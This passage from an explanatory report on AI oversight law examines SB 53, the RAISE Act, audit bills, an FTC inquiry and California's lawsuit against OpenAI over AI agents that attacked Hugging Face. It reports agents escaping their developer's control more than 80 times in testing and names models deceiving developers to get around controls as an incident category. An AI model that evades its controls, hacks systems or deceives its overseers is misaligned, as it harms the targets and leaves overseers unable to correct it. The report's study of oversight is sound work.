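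SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, but the state receives the company's own summary of the risks, and nothing in the law lets officials check it by running the model. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could plausibly argue that a serious break-in at another firm fit neither category.

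Other legislation deals with auditing. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers gain a defence against some lawsuits. That design would encourage companies to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, proposed that auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. The FRONTIER Act has been proposed in Congress, but gives no authority any power unless it passes.

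The Federal Trade Commission can act under existing law. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, describes the inquiry as following the Hugging Face attack, although Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Myrow also says that such investigations can take years. The commission has compelled information from AI companies before, ordering Anthropic, OpenAI and three large technology companies in January 2024 to explain their business partnerships. A year later its staff published a report that described the partnerships but did not release the underlying documents. If the current inquiry follows the same course, the public will see the government's conclusions but not the evidence for them.

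### What California's subpoenas produced

After the attack, the first major test of the legal power to demand evidence began with state subpoenas. Alabama's attorney general announced one on 24 August and called OpenAI's oversight completely lacking (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California served its own in the autumn. On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI for misleading the public about the safety of its testing and for creating a public nuisance.

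OpenAI told California Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. METR and Redwood could not have established this, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Casar had asked Anthropic a similar question but received no figure.

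But the number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as "lost control", how severe each incident was and how many tests OpenAI ran. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, which makes the others sound comparable. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe. Bonta's office wanted details that would let it judge this itself, and says OpenAI refused to provide them. Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times.

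No court has ruled on these allegations. If the case continues, each side will have to give the other relevant evidence in a process called discovery. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. OpenAI could not end discovery by withdrawing an invitation, as it could end an evaluator's review, and a judge could punish it for hiding or destroying evidence. Fifteen other states have demanded that it preserve its records of the attack. But a settlement would end discovery early, and courts often allow companies to keep trade secrets out of the public file.

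California seeks fines of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would pay up to $400,000 in total. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the more serious threats to OpenAI are orders to change how it tests models and to give up any profits the court finds it gained unlawfully.

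### What a subpoena cannot supply

The law can penalize a lab for false statements, which a verifier's contract rarely does. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for the biggest developers. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones. These laws give a lab's lawyers a reason to check what it publishes. They would be less useful against a technically accurate statement, such as Anthropic's that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. SB 53 also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

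An authority also needs people who can understand what it receives. Even METR's investigators could check only part of the AI-written analysis they relied on after the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI gave Bonta complete records of 80 incidents, his lawyers, who lack METR's experience, would face a similar problem. They would probably have to hire some of the same few experts who already depend on the labs for access.

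Legal privilege can keep some evidence from an authority even when it has the power to demand evidence. A company that investigates an incident through its lawyers, as OpenAI did using CrowdStrike after the attack, can often withhold the resulting analysis, though it can't hide the original logs by giving them to a lawyer. The authority may therefore get the raw transcripts but not the explanation written by the people who understood them best.

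Laws also change more slowly than models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a more efficient model could fall below the threshold and be equally dangerous. An annual audit in March 2026 would have missed both the early and later checkpoints of Mythos Preview. Annual audits would be more useful for examining practices that last longer than a checkpoint, such as whether a company keeps complete logs and responds to alerts.

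### The case against mandates

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire outside auditors every year. Newsom argued that regulating models by size could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same problem affects the threshold in SB 53, which he signed a year later. This problem is a good reason to revise thresholds often, but it does little to justify letting the largest developers decide what officials may see.

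Some opponents object to audits in particular because the science is immature. If a law required certain tests, companies might optimise for those tests and ignore dangers that the tests miss. The AI Security Institute judged that outside tests could not yet certify a system as safe, which supports this objection. But a government doesn't need a reliable test of safety to demand an incident log or ask how many times a company lost control of its models.

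Others object to separate rules in every state. California and New York already set different deadlines for reporting incidents. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. That month Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing a possible federal attempt to override such laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). A single federal law would be simpler for companies, but until Congress passes one, overriding the state laws would leave the public relying on older, general powers like those of the Federal Trade Commission. OpenAI makes a related complaint that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. If that is true, it is a reason to question the other labs too.

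Companies may also object on free speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the Constitution by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An AI lab could raise a similar objection to being required to give an opinion on how dangerous its model is. A demand for existing logs would be much easier to defend, because the company wouldn't have to express an opinion.

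Mandates could also make companies less candid. If staff expect a prosecutor to read their messages, they may stop writing down their doubts, and later investigators will find less evidence. The three dismissals suggest that staff can learn caution even without a prosecutor. Lawmakers can reduce this loss of evidence by specifying which records a company must keep. SB 53 already requires developers that redact a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years, but it does not require them to keep a complete transcript of every test.
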